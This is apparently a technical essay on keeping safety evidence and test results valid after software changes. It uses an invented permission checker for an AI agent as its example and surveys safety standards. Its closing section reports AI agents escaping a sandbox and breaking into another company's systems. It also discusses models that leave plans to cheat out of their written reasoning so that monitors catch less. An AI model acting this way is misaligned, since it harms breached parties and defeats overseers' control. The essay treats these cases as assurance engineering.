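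### Where φ could come from

Even in the car example, the evidence supports the direction of the comparison better than the value of φ. Adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of driving in the colder months and 9 percent in the warmer ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that this difference motivates a φ of 0.9, but they do not derive that value from the percentages, and someone else could choose 0.8 or 0.95 from the same data.

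Salako and colleagues recommend basing φ on the history of similar systems. If the new version differs from the old one only because developers fixed known faults, the relevant history is how often such fixes have made a system of similar complexity less reliable. If the developers used better methods, the evidence is weaker, because it concerns the products of those methods in general. The new version could still be less reliable than the old one, either because it is unusually bad for the better process or because the old one was unusually good for the worse process.

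The permission checker team's own past gate runs imply a 14 percent chance that the 30 safety-relevant commits introduced a regression. If the other commits cannot affect safety, the remaining 86 percent could serve as a first estimate of φ, because a version without a new fault is no worse than the one before. A good record for the old version does not undermine this estimate, as long as the chance of a regression is unrelated to how reliable the checker was. Combined with 95 percent confidence in the old version, the estimate guarantees at least 81 percent confidence that the current checker meets the bound of 0.001.

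If the gate's tests catch only half of all regressions, φ falls to 74 percent and the guarantee to 69 percent. Passing the gate on the current commit would rule out the regressions that the tests can detect and bring φ back to 86 percent.

History is a weaker guide if the software includes a trained model, such as a monitor that recognises dangerous commands. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to machine-learning systems can't be relied on to reduce failures, and that the failure rate may go up and down from one repair to the next. If it did, a φ much above one half would be hard to defend for a retrained monitor, and the old record would be worth very little.

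## Reviewing changes for their effect on safety claims

To find which safety claims are in doubt, a reviewer has to work out which test results each change affects and which claims depend on those results. A 14 percent chance that the safety-relevant commits introduced a regression does not identify those claims.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide it into four parts. For the permission checker, these might be:

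- a requirement: the agent must not delete the company's backups
- an argument: the checker recognises every command that would delete a backup (detection), and a command that the checker refuses cannot run (enforcement)
- evidence: the results of the gate's tests for detection and enforcement
- context: the company keeps its backups in the folders on a certain list, and the agent can start programs only through the checker

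Engineers can write the safety argument as text or draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, where arrows connect each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. Kelly and McDermid prefer the diagram because it is hard to see what depends on what in a long text.

Suppose one of the 180 commits rewrote the command splitter, making the detection results stale. The detection claim and the requirement that depends on it would then lose their support.

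Another commit adds a scheduler that lets the agent start programs at a set time without going through the checker. If the scheduler is in a new file that no existing test uses, a tool that selects tests by their dependencies will select none, because nothing the old tests depended on has changed. But the context no longer holds, because the agent now has a second way to start programs. A reviewer reading the safety case could notice this if somebody wrote the assumption down. According to Kelly and McDermid, many existing safety cases leave such assumptions implicit.

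### From a challenge to a repaired argument

Kelly and McDermid's maintenance process has five steps. The first three assess the damage, and the last two repair it:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Mark the requirement, evidence or context that it challenges.
3. Follow the arrows to find every claim that the challenge could affect.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
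5. Work down from the highest damaged claim, restating claims where necessary, until they again match the evidence.

The first step can be the hardest, because some challenges to a safety case involve no change to the system. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns train drivers when they have passed a danger signal. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to the buzzer. If it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption is no longer true. The same could happen if the permission checker asked a person to confirm doubtful commands.

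In the third step, a challenge to a piece of evidence spreads upwards to every claim that relies on it. A challenge to the context also spreads downwards, because supporting claims inherit the context of the claim above them. This tracing deliberately marks everything that could be affected, and an engineer then decides which marks to dismiss.

Wrongly dismissing a possible effect of a change can hide all the consequences that follow from that effect, so Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each dismissal. Somebody else can check a reason like "This commit changes only the date format in the log, and no detection test reads the log", but can't check "low risk".

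There are three ways to repair an argument: find new evidence, restrict the context, or weaken the requirement. The permission checker's team could, for example, rerun the detection tests to get new evidence or switch off the scheduler to restrict the context. Weakening the requirement also makes the safety case consistent again, but it doesn't make the backups any safer. Any repair can damage another part of the argument, so the team also has to trace the repair's effects.

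Kelly and McDermid give an example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. Code analysis puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The test result still supports the five-second claim by a wide margin, so the engineers could accept the weaker argument for now or postpone the repair. Kelly and McDermid consider it most effective to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would restate the lower-level claim about the worst case, and the five-second claim would stand.

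The second source of evidence helps here because the tool's flaw does not affect the tests. A commit that changed the response code would make both results stale. The margin might still help, since a small change is unlikely to double the response time, but a claim that a command can't run has no such margin.

### Flagging out-of-date evidence automatically

The arrows in a safety case connect evidence to claims, but they don't show which version of the code the evidence came from. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose adding this information. Each piece of evidence would carry its own version number and an input manifest, which lists everything used to produce it, with versions. A tool could then flag evidence as out of date if

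a listed input's current version > the version in the manifest

The build tool make applies the same idea to files, rebuilding a file when one of its inputs is newer. Jaradat and Graydon's example is a system that warns truck drivers before they run out of fuel. An engineer merges two parts of its design and updates the claims about what those parts do, but forgets an earlier analysis showing that the design cannot get stuck. The manifest for that analysis lists the old design, so the tool would flag the analysis. If the manifests also covered the inputs of each input, the tool could follow longer chains, for example from a component's life test to a failure analysis and then to a calculation that uses that analysis.

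For the permission checker, the manifests would connect the 420 tests that depend on changed code to the claims they support. Git's commit hashes have no numerical order, so the tool would have to check whether the versions differ, not which is greater. This is also safer, because the original rule raises no flag when the team rolls a file back to a version older than the one it tested, even though the test result belongs to different code.

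Jaradat and Graydon had not built or evaluated such a tool, so the paper does not show how many false alarms it would raise. A manifest that listed the whole repository as one input would flag every result after every commit, and engineers would soon ignore the flags.

### When a claim needs several results together

Reviewers need to know how results combine to support a claim, as well as which results are stale. In the reactor example, either the analysis or the tests could support the claim on its own. The permission checker's requirement needs both detection and enforcement, because recognising a forbidden command doesn't help if the command can still run. Kelly and McDermid's diagrams use the same arrow for both kinds of support. Their tracing would mark the permission checker's requirement as damaged if either result became stale, but a reviewer could wrongly dismiss the mark because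 the other result is still current.

*Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) addresses how a coding agent returning to a program should decide which results from earlier work it needs as evidence. Goswami calls the properties that a change must preserve "obligations". An automated check lists the obligations that a set of evidence establishes directly, then applies rules such as "if A and B hold, C holds" until it can add nothing new. The evidence is sufficient if every required obligation is on the final list. The assurance envelope is the sufficient set that requires the fewest resources.

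Goswami first built small graphs by hand from the results of earlier coding-agent projects. In one project, IronBlocks, a gate has to stop invalid actions from taking effect. One result showed that the gate recognises such actions, and another showed that its decision controls what happens next. The rule for supporting the claim that the gate stops invalid actions required both results. For comparison, Goswami tried a simplified method that replaced this rule with two separate links, so that either result appeared sufficient. The method selected only one result, which was not enough to support the claim.

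The other hand-built graphs show different ways evidence can fall short. One Rust program passed its build and local checks but failed a check on event sequences, so no selection of the existing results could support a task that required correct sequences. In a version of the game Pong, the ball's path was slightly too steep for a new requirement. All 21 existing tests passed and their results were still current, but the tests did not cover that requirement.

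Goswami then ran 267 evaluations on 249 computer-generated graphs. The simplified method gave invalid support in 135 evaluations (51 percent), including 30 where no sufficient evidence existed. It failed every time in the four groups of graphs where some obligations needed several results together, and never in the other four groups. The overall failure rate therefore reflects the mix of graphs Goswami chose and is not an estimate for real safety cases.

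Goswami supplied the obligations and rules to the program. For a real change, finding them may be the harder task. If nobody had written down that the permission checker needs enforcement as well as detection, the program would have accepted the detection tests alone.

The study also assumed that each result still applied to the current version, so it did not test stale evidence. But its logic extends to that case. If a claim needs two results and one goes stale, the other can't support the claim alone. The permission checker might have refused 3,000 forbidden commands this morning, but the backups could still be at risk if the enforcement tests predate the scheduler. Doubts about the two results also add up, so 90 percent confidence in each guarantees only 80 percent confidence that both hold.

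### How engineers analyse changes in practice

Much of this tracing seems to happen by hand, judging by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues' *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016). The survey asked about impact analysis, which means working out what a change affects, and collected 97 valid responses from people in 16 fields, including aerospace, railways and cars. Not everyone answered every question, so the percentages below come from 72 to 90 people each.

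When a safety case changed, 56 percent of respondents worked out the consequences entirely by hand, by reading documents or asking colleagues. The share was 32 percent for changes to source code and highest, at 68 percent, for changes to assumptions and operating conditions, which include the permission checker's scheduler. Half of the respondents said they lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects. Only 4 percent had never found it difficult to determine how a change affected safety, and more experienced respondents reported such problems almost as often as others.

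The survey also raises doubts about whether safety cases keep up with the systems they describe. About 29 percent of respondents said that changes to other evidence had affected the safety case in few or none of their projects. De la Vara and colleagues offer two harmless explanations: engineers may have finished making changes before they wrote the safety case, or the changes may not have mattered to it. A third possibility is that engineers neglected to update it, and the answers don't show which of the three applies.

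The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample is not random. The answers are also self-reported. The responses date from November 2013 to January 2014, long before coding agents, so these percentages should not be read as current rates.

### Approvals and accumulated changes

A reviewer's approval is also evidence about a particular version. Suppose a reviewer approves a change to the permission checker on Monday, and the author adds a commit on Tuesday and merges everything on Wednesday. The change is recorded as approved, but nobody has reviewed Tuesday's commit. A team can prevent this by making approvals lapse whenever new commits arrive, which GitHub offers as a setting.

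This rule creates extra work. Someone who has to approve the same change for a fourth time because of a corrected comment will probably read it less carefully. A team could keep approvals valid after edits to comments and formatting if a tool confirms the compiled code is identical.

Lapsing approvals only help until the merge. Afterwards, an approval stays on record even if a later commit removes something the reviewer relied on. Consider three more commits in the permission checker's gap:

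- Commit 20 adds an option to skip the check for commands that affect only temporary folders. The option is off by default.
- Commit 75 changes the backup script so that it writes each new backup to a temporary folder first.
- Commit 140 switches the option on to make the agent faster.

A reviewer could reasonably approve each commit on its own, but together they allow the agent to delete a new backup before it reaches permanent storage.

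Reviewers cannot check such combinations one by one, since 180 commits form 16,110 pairs. They can more practically compare the commit where the gate last ran with the current commit and consider how the differences affect each safety claim. For the backup requirement, they would check for changes in how the checker decides, where backups are stored and how the agent can start programs. The comparison has to begin at the last executed gate, because starting at the latest release or review could leave out changes that the full gate has never tested.

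Reviewing the accumulated change doesn't replace reviewing individual commits. A direct comparison leaves out the commit messages where developers explain their reasons, and 180 commits are a lot to read at once. Reviewers are more likely to understand a change properly while it is small and its author still remembers it.

Safety-relevant paths also need a reviewer who is independent of the author. Coding agents make this independence harder to establish. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the record may show two accounts even though only one person was involved. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may share its misunderstanding. A reasonable rule is that the approver must be a person who neither wrote nor requested the change.

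The same rule should cover the list of safety-relevant paths, the gate's tests and the settings that make checks compulsory. Otherwise, one commit could remove a directory from the list and the next could change files in that directory without independent review.

### Review when AI writes most of the code

All these rules take people's time, and AI-written code can use it up quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

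Monthly pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

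The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some changes need no comment, but a doubled load with no increase in commented reviews suggests that reviewers were examining less of the code closely.

Reverts did not become more common as a share of pull requests. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the revert rate does not capture undetected defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. It is especially weak evidence about the quality of constraint software, because if a commit made the permission checker allow a forbidden command, nobody would revert it until someone noticed the problem.

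These figures come from one company that had unlimited access to AI tools and whose software was not safety-critical, so other teams may see smaller changes. At the company's final rates, about ten of the permission checker's 30 safety-relevant commits would have had no human review and about six would have received a written comment, assuming each commit was a separate pull request.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go in without human review and tracking the code that people no longer look at. For the permission checker, that probably means using automated review for many routine changes outside the safety-relevant paths, which would give human reviewers time for the safety paths and the accumulated change. Approvals that lapse add to reviewers' load, so a strict rule on lapsing is also easier to sustain if it applies only to safety-relevant code.

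### Naming the tested commit

The sentence "The permission checker passes all 1,200 tests" hides most of what a reviewer needs to know. An accurate version, with invented dates and shortened commit hashes, would be:

> On 25 September, all 1,200 tests passed on commit 3f9c2ab. The version now guarding the agent is b71e04d, 180 commits later, and the full set has not run on it. Thirty of the 180 commits changed safety-relevant directories, and 54 of the 90 changed functions have not run in any test since their latest change.

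The first sentence will remain true, but the others could be wrong after the next commit or test run, so it is better to have a program generate them from the test records and version history than to have someone copy them from the previous report.

If the team reran only the 420 affected tests, the report would have to name both tested commits. It would still need a separate entry for the scheduler, because none of the 1,200 tests checks whether the agent can start a program without going through the permission checker.

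## What safety standards require after a change

A team with no outside obligations can choose whether to rerun 420 of the permission checker's tests, all 1,200 or none. In industrial control, aviation and medicine, published rules restrict that choice. The rules differ mainly in who decides how much to retest, and in whether any old result can still be used after a change to safety-critical code.

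### IEC 61508: more retesting at higher integrity levels

Part 3 of IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, covers software. The second edition (IEC, 2010) replaced the 1998 edition and is currently in force. A third edition would add requirements on regression testing (IEC, 2026). Voting on it is due to close on 13 November 2026, and it should be available in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

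The rules on modification apply once software has been released. An assessors' guide to the 2010 edition, the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), describes what an assessor should find:

1. Someone submits a request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect.
2. Engineers analyse the impact and identify the affected code, the affected documents and the tests to run.
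3. An authorised person approves the change on the basis of that analysis.
4. If the change affects safety, the team goes back to the appropriate phase of development, such as the design, and works forward from there.
5. The team checks the result and records the request, the analysis and the test results together.

The main question for old evidence is how much the team has to recheck after a change. The standard's overview of techniques (IEC, 2000) gives three options: the changed module, all affected modules or the complete system. The choice depends on how many modules the change affects, how critical they are and what kind of change it is.

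The standard's requirements also depend on the system's safety integrity level, which rises with how much people depend on the system for their safety. The table shows the grading in a late draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997). Verifying a module means checking it against its specification, and validating a system means showing that it meets its safety requirements.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
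|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the impact | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify the changed module again | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify affected modules again | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Validate the complete system again | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

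A team can leave out a "highly recommended" measure if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees. The 2010 edition also allows regression validation, a rerun of selected validation tests, as an alternative to revalidating the complete system. A team at level 3 can therefore argue to the assessor for keeping some old results.

That person must be more independent at higher levels. According to the assessors' guide, a competent person who took no part in the work may be enough at level 1. Level 3 calls for at least a separate department, and level 4 for a separate organisation.

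The old evidence also depends on the installation. Rockwell Automation's *Validate the Project*, a manual for safety controllers, warns that a validation test is valid only for the specific application tested. Engineers who move the same program to another site must repeat the validation with the new sensors, wiring and networks. The manual also tells engineers to test every shutdown function, because normal operation may never use them.

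Stålhane, Katta and Myklebust point out in *Change Impact Analysis in Agile Development* that the standard doesn't explain how to carry out or document the impact analysis that these requirements depend on. This lets developers and assessors agree on what suits each case, but it leaves companies new to the field with nothing to follow. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues write in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that inadequate impact analysis reports have kept some products from being approved and delayed others by months or even years.

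### Aircraft software

Makers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised it as an acceptable method in Advisory Circular 20-115D, issued in 2017. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

After a change, the developer reviews the system's safety assessment and traces requirements, data, timing and the order in which code runs to find which parts of the software the change affects. These can extend well beyond the edited code. The developer verifies the affected parts again to the standard required for their safety level and may keep the earlier results for the rest.

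A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. If a new compiler or different settings produce different instructions, earlier test results may no longer be valid, even if nobody has edited the program. A method that compares only source text, such as the one Alenezi proposes, would miss this change.

Under US regulations, the FAA's involvement in a change to an aircraft's approved design depends on whether the change is minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or anything else that matters for airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change under a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting the supporting data, while a major change needs that data and a specific approval. The 2017 circular also sets conditions for modifying software approved under an earlier edition of DO-178, so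 a small correction to an old system doesn't automatically require redoing all its evidence to the newer standard.

### NASA software

NASA requires the project manager to plan and conduct regression testing to show that changes have not introduced defects or security vulnerabilities into software that was already integrated or tested. The rule is the same in revisions C and D of the agency's software requirements.

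The accompanying handbook page, NASA's *SWE-191*, explains how to apply it. After the first release, any modification, including a configuration change, triggers regression testing. For ordinary code, the team can use an impact analysis to choose a subset of tests, which should always include those that have found errors before. Very minor changes usually need less testing.

After any change to safety-critical code, even a minor one, the team must repeat all the safety tests. The same applies to changes in other software on the same platform, so an edit to a logging program can require the team to repeat the safety tests of the control program that runs beside it.

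This exception limits the damage from a poor impact analysis, because nobody can decide that a safety test is irrelevant. A team also cannot carry over a safety test's old pass, however good the evidence that the change could not have affected the result.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats how much to test after a change as a separate question from whether the manufacturer needs the agency's permission to release the changed software.

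FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, the guidance that also contains the recall figures, covers the first. Under its section on changes, copied in Elsmar's *Software Validation After a Change*, the manufacturer has to re-establish that the software is valid after even a small change. The manufacturer analyses the effect on the whole system and then runs enough regression tests to show that "unchanged but vulnerable" parts still work. The guidance doesn't require a fixed share of the tests. In 2025 FDA replaced the part of the guidance on software used in manufacturing, but not this section.

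For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must submit a new application to FDA if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes and documents this judgement, but FDA can later disagree. A change that doesn't require a new application can still need thorough retesting.

Manufacturers can also agree on changes with FDA in advance. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and FDA published final guidance on using them for devices with AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. The original approval already covers the new version, but earlier test results do not carry over, because each version has to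 pass the agreed tests.

### Security approvals that name a version

In all these regimes, someone judges how much a change matters. Two widely used security regimes have a stricter default. Approval covers only one identified version, and a changed version is unapproved until the approving body extends the approval to it.

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and checks digital signatures. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme run by the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issues a certificate listing the exact version and the environments in which it was tested.

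Any change to the module, even a single line, produces a version that isn't on the certificate. What follows depends on the change:

- If it does not affect security, the laboratory confirms this and the programme can add the new version to the certificate.
- If it has a limited effect on security, the laboratory tests the affected requirements again and runs a set of regression tests.
- If it is more extensive, the module needs a full validation.

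The laboratory can reuse some of its earlier work in the first two cases, but the vendor can't extend the certificate on its own authority.

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. It handles changed products through a procedure called assurance continuity. The developer writes an impact analysis report, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. For a minor change, the certification body adds the new version to the existing certificate, usually without new laboratory tests. For a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again, though it can reuse earlier findings on parts the change did not affect.

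Maintaining a certificate this way does not involve checking the product against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. A certificate can therefore list this month's version even though its analysis of possible attacks is three years old.

### An approved version with a known flaw

Suppose the permission checker uses a validated cryptographic module to confirm that the company signed its rule files. A researcher publishes a way to forge the signatures. The vendor releases a corrected module the next day, but extending the certificate to cover it takes four months. During that time, the company can either keep using the approved module despite its known flaw or install the corrected one before it is approved.

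US agencies have faced two requirements that can conflict. They must use validated cryptography, and NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected. In 2021, the country's cybersecurity agency also ordered them to fix vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, normally within two weeks for newer ones.

There is a good case for keeping the approved version. Attackers may be unable to reach the known flaw in this installation, or the company may be able to block access to it, for example by accepting rule files only from one isolated machine. The flaw is at least understood, whereas a hurried fix may introduce unknown faults. CrowdStrike's July update was also meant to improve security, and it did more immediate damage than most attacks. An exception for urgent fixes is also easy to abuse, because a vendor could label any change a security fix to avoid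 laboratory testing.

The case for installing the correction is that the certificate no longer describes the risk. Its tests missed the flaw, and attackers now know about it. Myklebust and colleagues remind engineers assessing a change that doing nothing also carries risks. Approval procedures tend to make those risks easy to overlook, because leaving a system as it is requires no approval. The probabilities often favour the correction too. At the checker team's rate, a one-commit fix has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a regression, while without the fix a forged signature would succeed every time.

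That comparison holds only if the company installs the fix and nothing else. If it moves to the vendor's latest version to get the fix, it may also install months of unrelated changes. At the same rate, 180 other commits would raise the chance of a regression to about 60 percent. Applying the fix to the approved version, which engineers call backporting, is usually better. The impact analysis then covers one change, and most of the old evidence remains relevant.

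Several regimes have procedures to shorten the wait:

- The FIPS 140-3 programme has a separate revalidation route for changes that correct publicly listed vulnerabilities.
- In its 2017 guidance on software changes, FDA advises that a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity generally needs no new application if it has no other effect on the device. The manufacturer still has to test it.
- The European Union's version of Common Criteria, called EUCC, allows a certification body to approve a vendor's patching procedure in advance. For a vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor can then release the correction while the laboratory is still evaluating it.

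The European procedure seems the most sensible of these for serious flaws. Customers get the correction at once, while the evaluation is still treated as unfinished. But it only helps vendors who have prepared, because the certification body has to examine their patching procedure before an emergency.

### The permission checker under IEC 61508 and NASA's rule

Neither regime covers the invented permission checker, but applying both to its 180 commits shows how much their requirements can differ. Suppose that 300 of its 1,200 tests are safety tests, and that 170 of those 300 are among the 420 tests that depend on changed code.

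| Regime | Tests to run | Old passes kept |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1, checking all affected modules | 420 | 780 |
| NASA, with a subset chosen for ordinary code | 550 | 650 |
| IEC 61508, level 3, validating the complete system | 1,200 | 0 |

Under NASA's guidance, the team would run the 420 affected tests and the other 130 safety tests. At level 1 of IEC 61508, it could keep the old passes for those 130 if the impact analysis showed that no commit affected them. At level 3, it would run every test unless the assessor accepted a smaller selection.

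NASA's more specific guidance is that every modified block or statement of code should have at least one test. Rerunning the old tests would not satisfy this if none of them reaches the 54 changed functions that remain untested, so the team would have to write new tests. IEC 61508 would also require the team to verify the changed modules, but how thoroughly depends on the integrity level and the agreed plan.

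NASA's rule and IEC 61508 differ most when all the tests pass. Current passing results, with a plan and a reasoned selection of tests, are most of the evidence NASA's rule requires. Under IEC 61508, the team would still fall short if it had merged the commits without authorised requests and impact analyses. One request can cover many commits, so the team would not need 180 requests, but writing them afterwards would defeat their purpose, because approval is supposed to depend on an analysis done before the work.

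This extra procedure would probably have caught the scheduler that bypasses the checker. Stålhane and colleagues quote the first part of IEC 61508 as requiring the impact analysis to include a hazard and risk analysis and to consider other changes being made at the same time. A reviewer following that clause would have to ask whether the scheduler creates a new way to delete the backups, which even the 1,200 passes in the last row of the table would not settle.

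### Whether these rules can work with daily merges

The main obstacle is the time people need for analysis and approval, since computers can repeat most software tests overnight. If each of the checker's 15 daily commits needed half an hour of impact analysis, the analysis alone would take seven and a half hours a day.

The rules are easier to follow if merging and releasing are separate. The modification procedure in IEC 61508 applies to released software, so developers can merge every day and carry out the formal procedure once per release. But every change made while a team is testing the software together with its hardware needs an impact analysis. For the permission checker, the team could deploy a tested version to control the agent and replace it every two weeks, however often developers merge. If the team deployed every merge immediately, each one would count as a modification of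 released software.

One release would still contain about 200 commits, which somebody would have to analyse. SafeScrum, a method from the same Norwegian researchers as the two papers on impact analysis, spreads this work out. It adapts Scrum, a common way of organising software work into sprints of one to four weeks. Developers first analyse a planned change as a whole. Then, as they choose each item for the next sprint, they check whether it could affect safety and record the answer. The assessor receives these records as part of the impact analysis report.

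Myklebust and colleagues propose a check for every item. In the version that Stålhane and colleagues adapted to IEC 60880, a stricter standard for nuclear power plants, only changes that alter the safety requirements need a new impact analysis, so corrections of errors found in testing normally don't need one. The second rule saves more time but would be risky for the permission checker, because a correction to the command splitter could make the detection results stale without changing any requirement.

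Stålhane and colleagues see nothing in IEC 60880 that rules out frequent changes, though they expect the amount of documentation to be a challenge. Software can generate part of the verification and test reports. They suggest a prototype tool for tracing which requirements and tests a change affects, but nobody had yet used it in this kind of development. SafeScrum is thus a plausible way to prepare a frequently changing program for certification, but the assessor still reviews a release and not every merge.

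The FDA's change plans come closer to continuous approval, because a manufacturer can release successive versions under one authorisation. A similar plan for the permission checker might let the team add entries to the list of forbidden commands at any time, as long as each new list passes all 1,200 tests. Changes to the command splitter or the default answer would be outside the plan and need a full review.

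Such a plan guards against faulty changes only if its test protocol can detect them. CrowdStrike's July files were the kind of routine addition that a plan would have covered. If the protocol had been based on the same twelve test cases, the company would have had advance permission to release the file that caused the crash.

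## Why software that constrains AI systems is a harder case

An old pass is harder to rely on when the software constrains an AI system. The standards for aircraft, medical devices and industrial controls mostly deal with equipment that can't look for ways around its own safety software, whereas an AI agent can, and it may also have written part of the software that constrains it. Constraint software can also stop working without anyone noticing, and a company can replace the AI model without changing a line of the constraint software's code.

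### Failures that nobody notices

If a commit makes the permission checker refuse harmless commands, the agent gets stuck and someone soon complains. A commit that makes it allow forbidden commands doesn't interrupt normal work, so nobody has a reason to report a fault until the agent runs one of those commands and a person notices the damage.

Such a failure can last for weeks even when there are signs of it. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that agents had already gained prohibited internet access by 26 May. On 26 June they obtained administrator access to an internal service that supplied software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff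 advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The evaluations kept running, and responders found evidence of the intrusion only after the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals that the company missed or did not act on.

Rarely used shutdown controls are especially likely to fail in this way. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the system that runs the models, so individual projects don't have to maintain their own. But a regression in that system could disable the control for every project, and without regular tests nobody would find out until they needed it.

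### Deleting a check can leave coverage at 100 percent

Suppose this function in the permission checker decides whether a command may run:

```
may_run(command):
    if deletes_backup(command):
        return "deny"
    return "allow"
```

A developer who wants to make the checker faster removes the condition and the "deny" line, so the function now allows everything. An existing test checks that the function allows a file-listing command, and the test passes. That test executed the only function that changed, so change coverage is 1 ÷ 1, or 100 percent.

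Statement coverage, a finer measure, would be no better. Before the edit, the harmless command executed two of the function's three statements, the condition and the final "allow". Now it executes the only statement left, so coverage has risen from 67 to 100 percent. Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it does not measure the loss of the protection that the edit removed.

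A refusal test would catch this. It submits a command that would delete a backup and passes only if the checker refuses. The test should also confirm that the backup is still there, because the checker might return "deny" while another part of the program runs the command anyway. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, makes a similar distinction in Praxa, software that stands between an AI agent and the services it uses. Praxa counts an action as completed only after separately checking the state of the service, even if the service has already acknowledged the request.

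A refusal test can also pass for the wrong reason. If the test's author misspells the backup folder's name, the checker may refuse because no such folder exists. A checker that refuses everything would pass every refusal test. The team can guard against both problems by pairing each forbidden command with a nearly identical permitted one, such as deleting a file from a scratch folder next to the backups. The pair passes only if the checker refuses the first command and allows the second.

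The team can check its refusal tests with a targeted form of mutation testing, which removes one protection at a time from a copy of the program and reruns the tests. If the checker has 40 protections and at least one test fails for 34 of the removals, a commit could remove any of the other six and the tests would still pass. For constraint software, the share of protections whose removal makes a test fail is a more useful figure than change coverage.

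### A result belongs to a code version and a model

If the company replaces the AI model behind the agent but nobody has changed the permission checker since its last full test run, the commit gap is still zero and every fingerprint still matches.

The passes from the 1,200 tests are still valid with the new model, because those tests send fixed commands straight to the checker without using a model. The claim that the backups are safe is less certain because it also depends on which commands the agent tries. The new model might write long scripts where the old one used single commands. The reliability bound of 0.001 is based on 3,000 commands drawn at random from a collection that matched the old agent's behaviour, and those commands may no longer represent real use.

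OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a new model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. It also recommends that evaluations match the length and variety of real tasks. If the permission checker's old agent ran ten commands per task and the new one runs 1,000, tests of short sessions won't show whether the checker can recognise a forbidden action spread over hundreds of steps.

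Test results for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning depend on the model as well as the monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of cheating when the model writes down its plan and 40 percent when it does not. If the old model wrote down its plan in 90 percent of cases, the monitor caught 89.5 percent overall. If the new model does so in half of them, the same monitor catches only 67.5 percent. These figures are invented, but a decline is realistic. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An assessor should therefore not assume that a monitor works as well on a more capable model as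 on the previous one.

A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products instead of its lighter research set-up. The lower rate therefore doesn't show how often the model would do this in a research run.

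A test record therefore needs an exact identifier for the model as well as a commit hash. Providers often offer models under a general name and may later update the model behind it. Creadore points out this weakness in one of his own experiments, where he recorded the name he used to request GPT-5.6 Sol but had no fixed snapshot of the model. Someone repeating the experiment later could use the same code and still not know whether the model was the same.

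### Test results tied to a revision in Praxa

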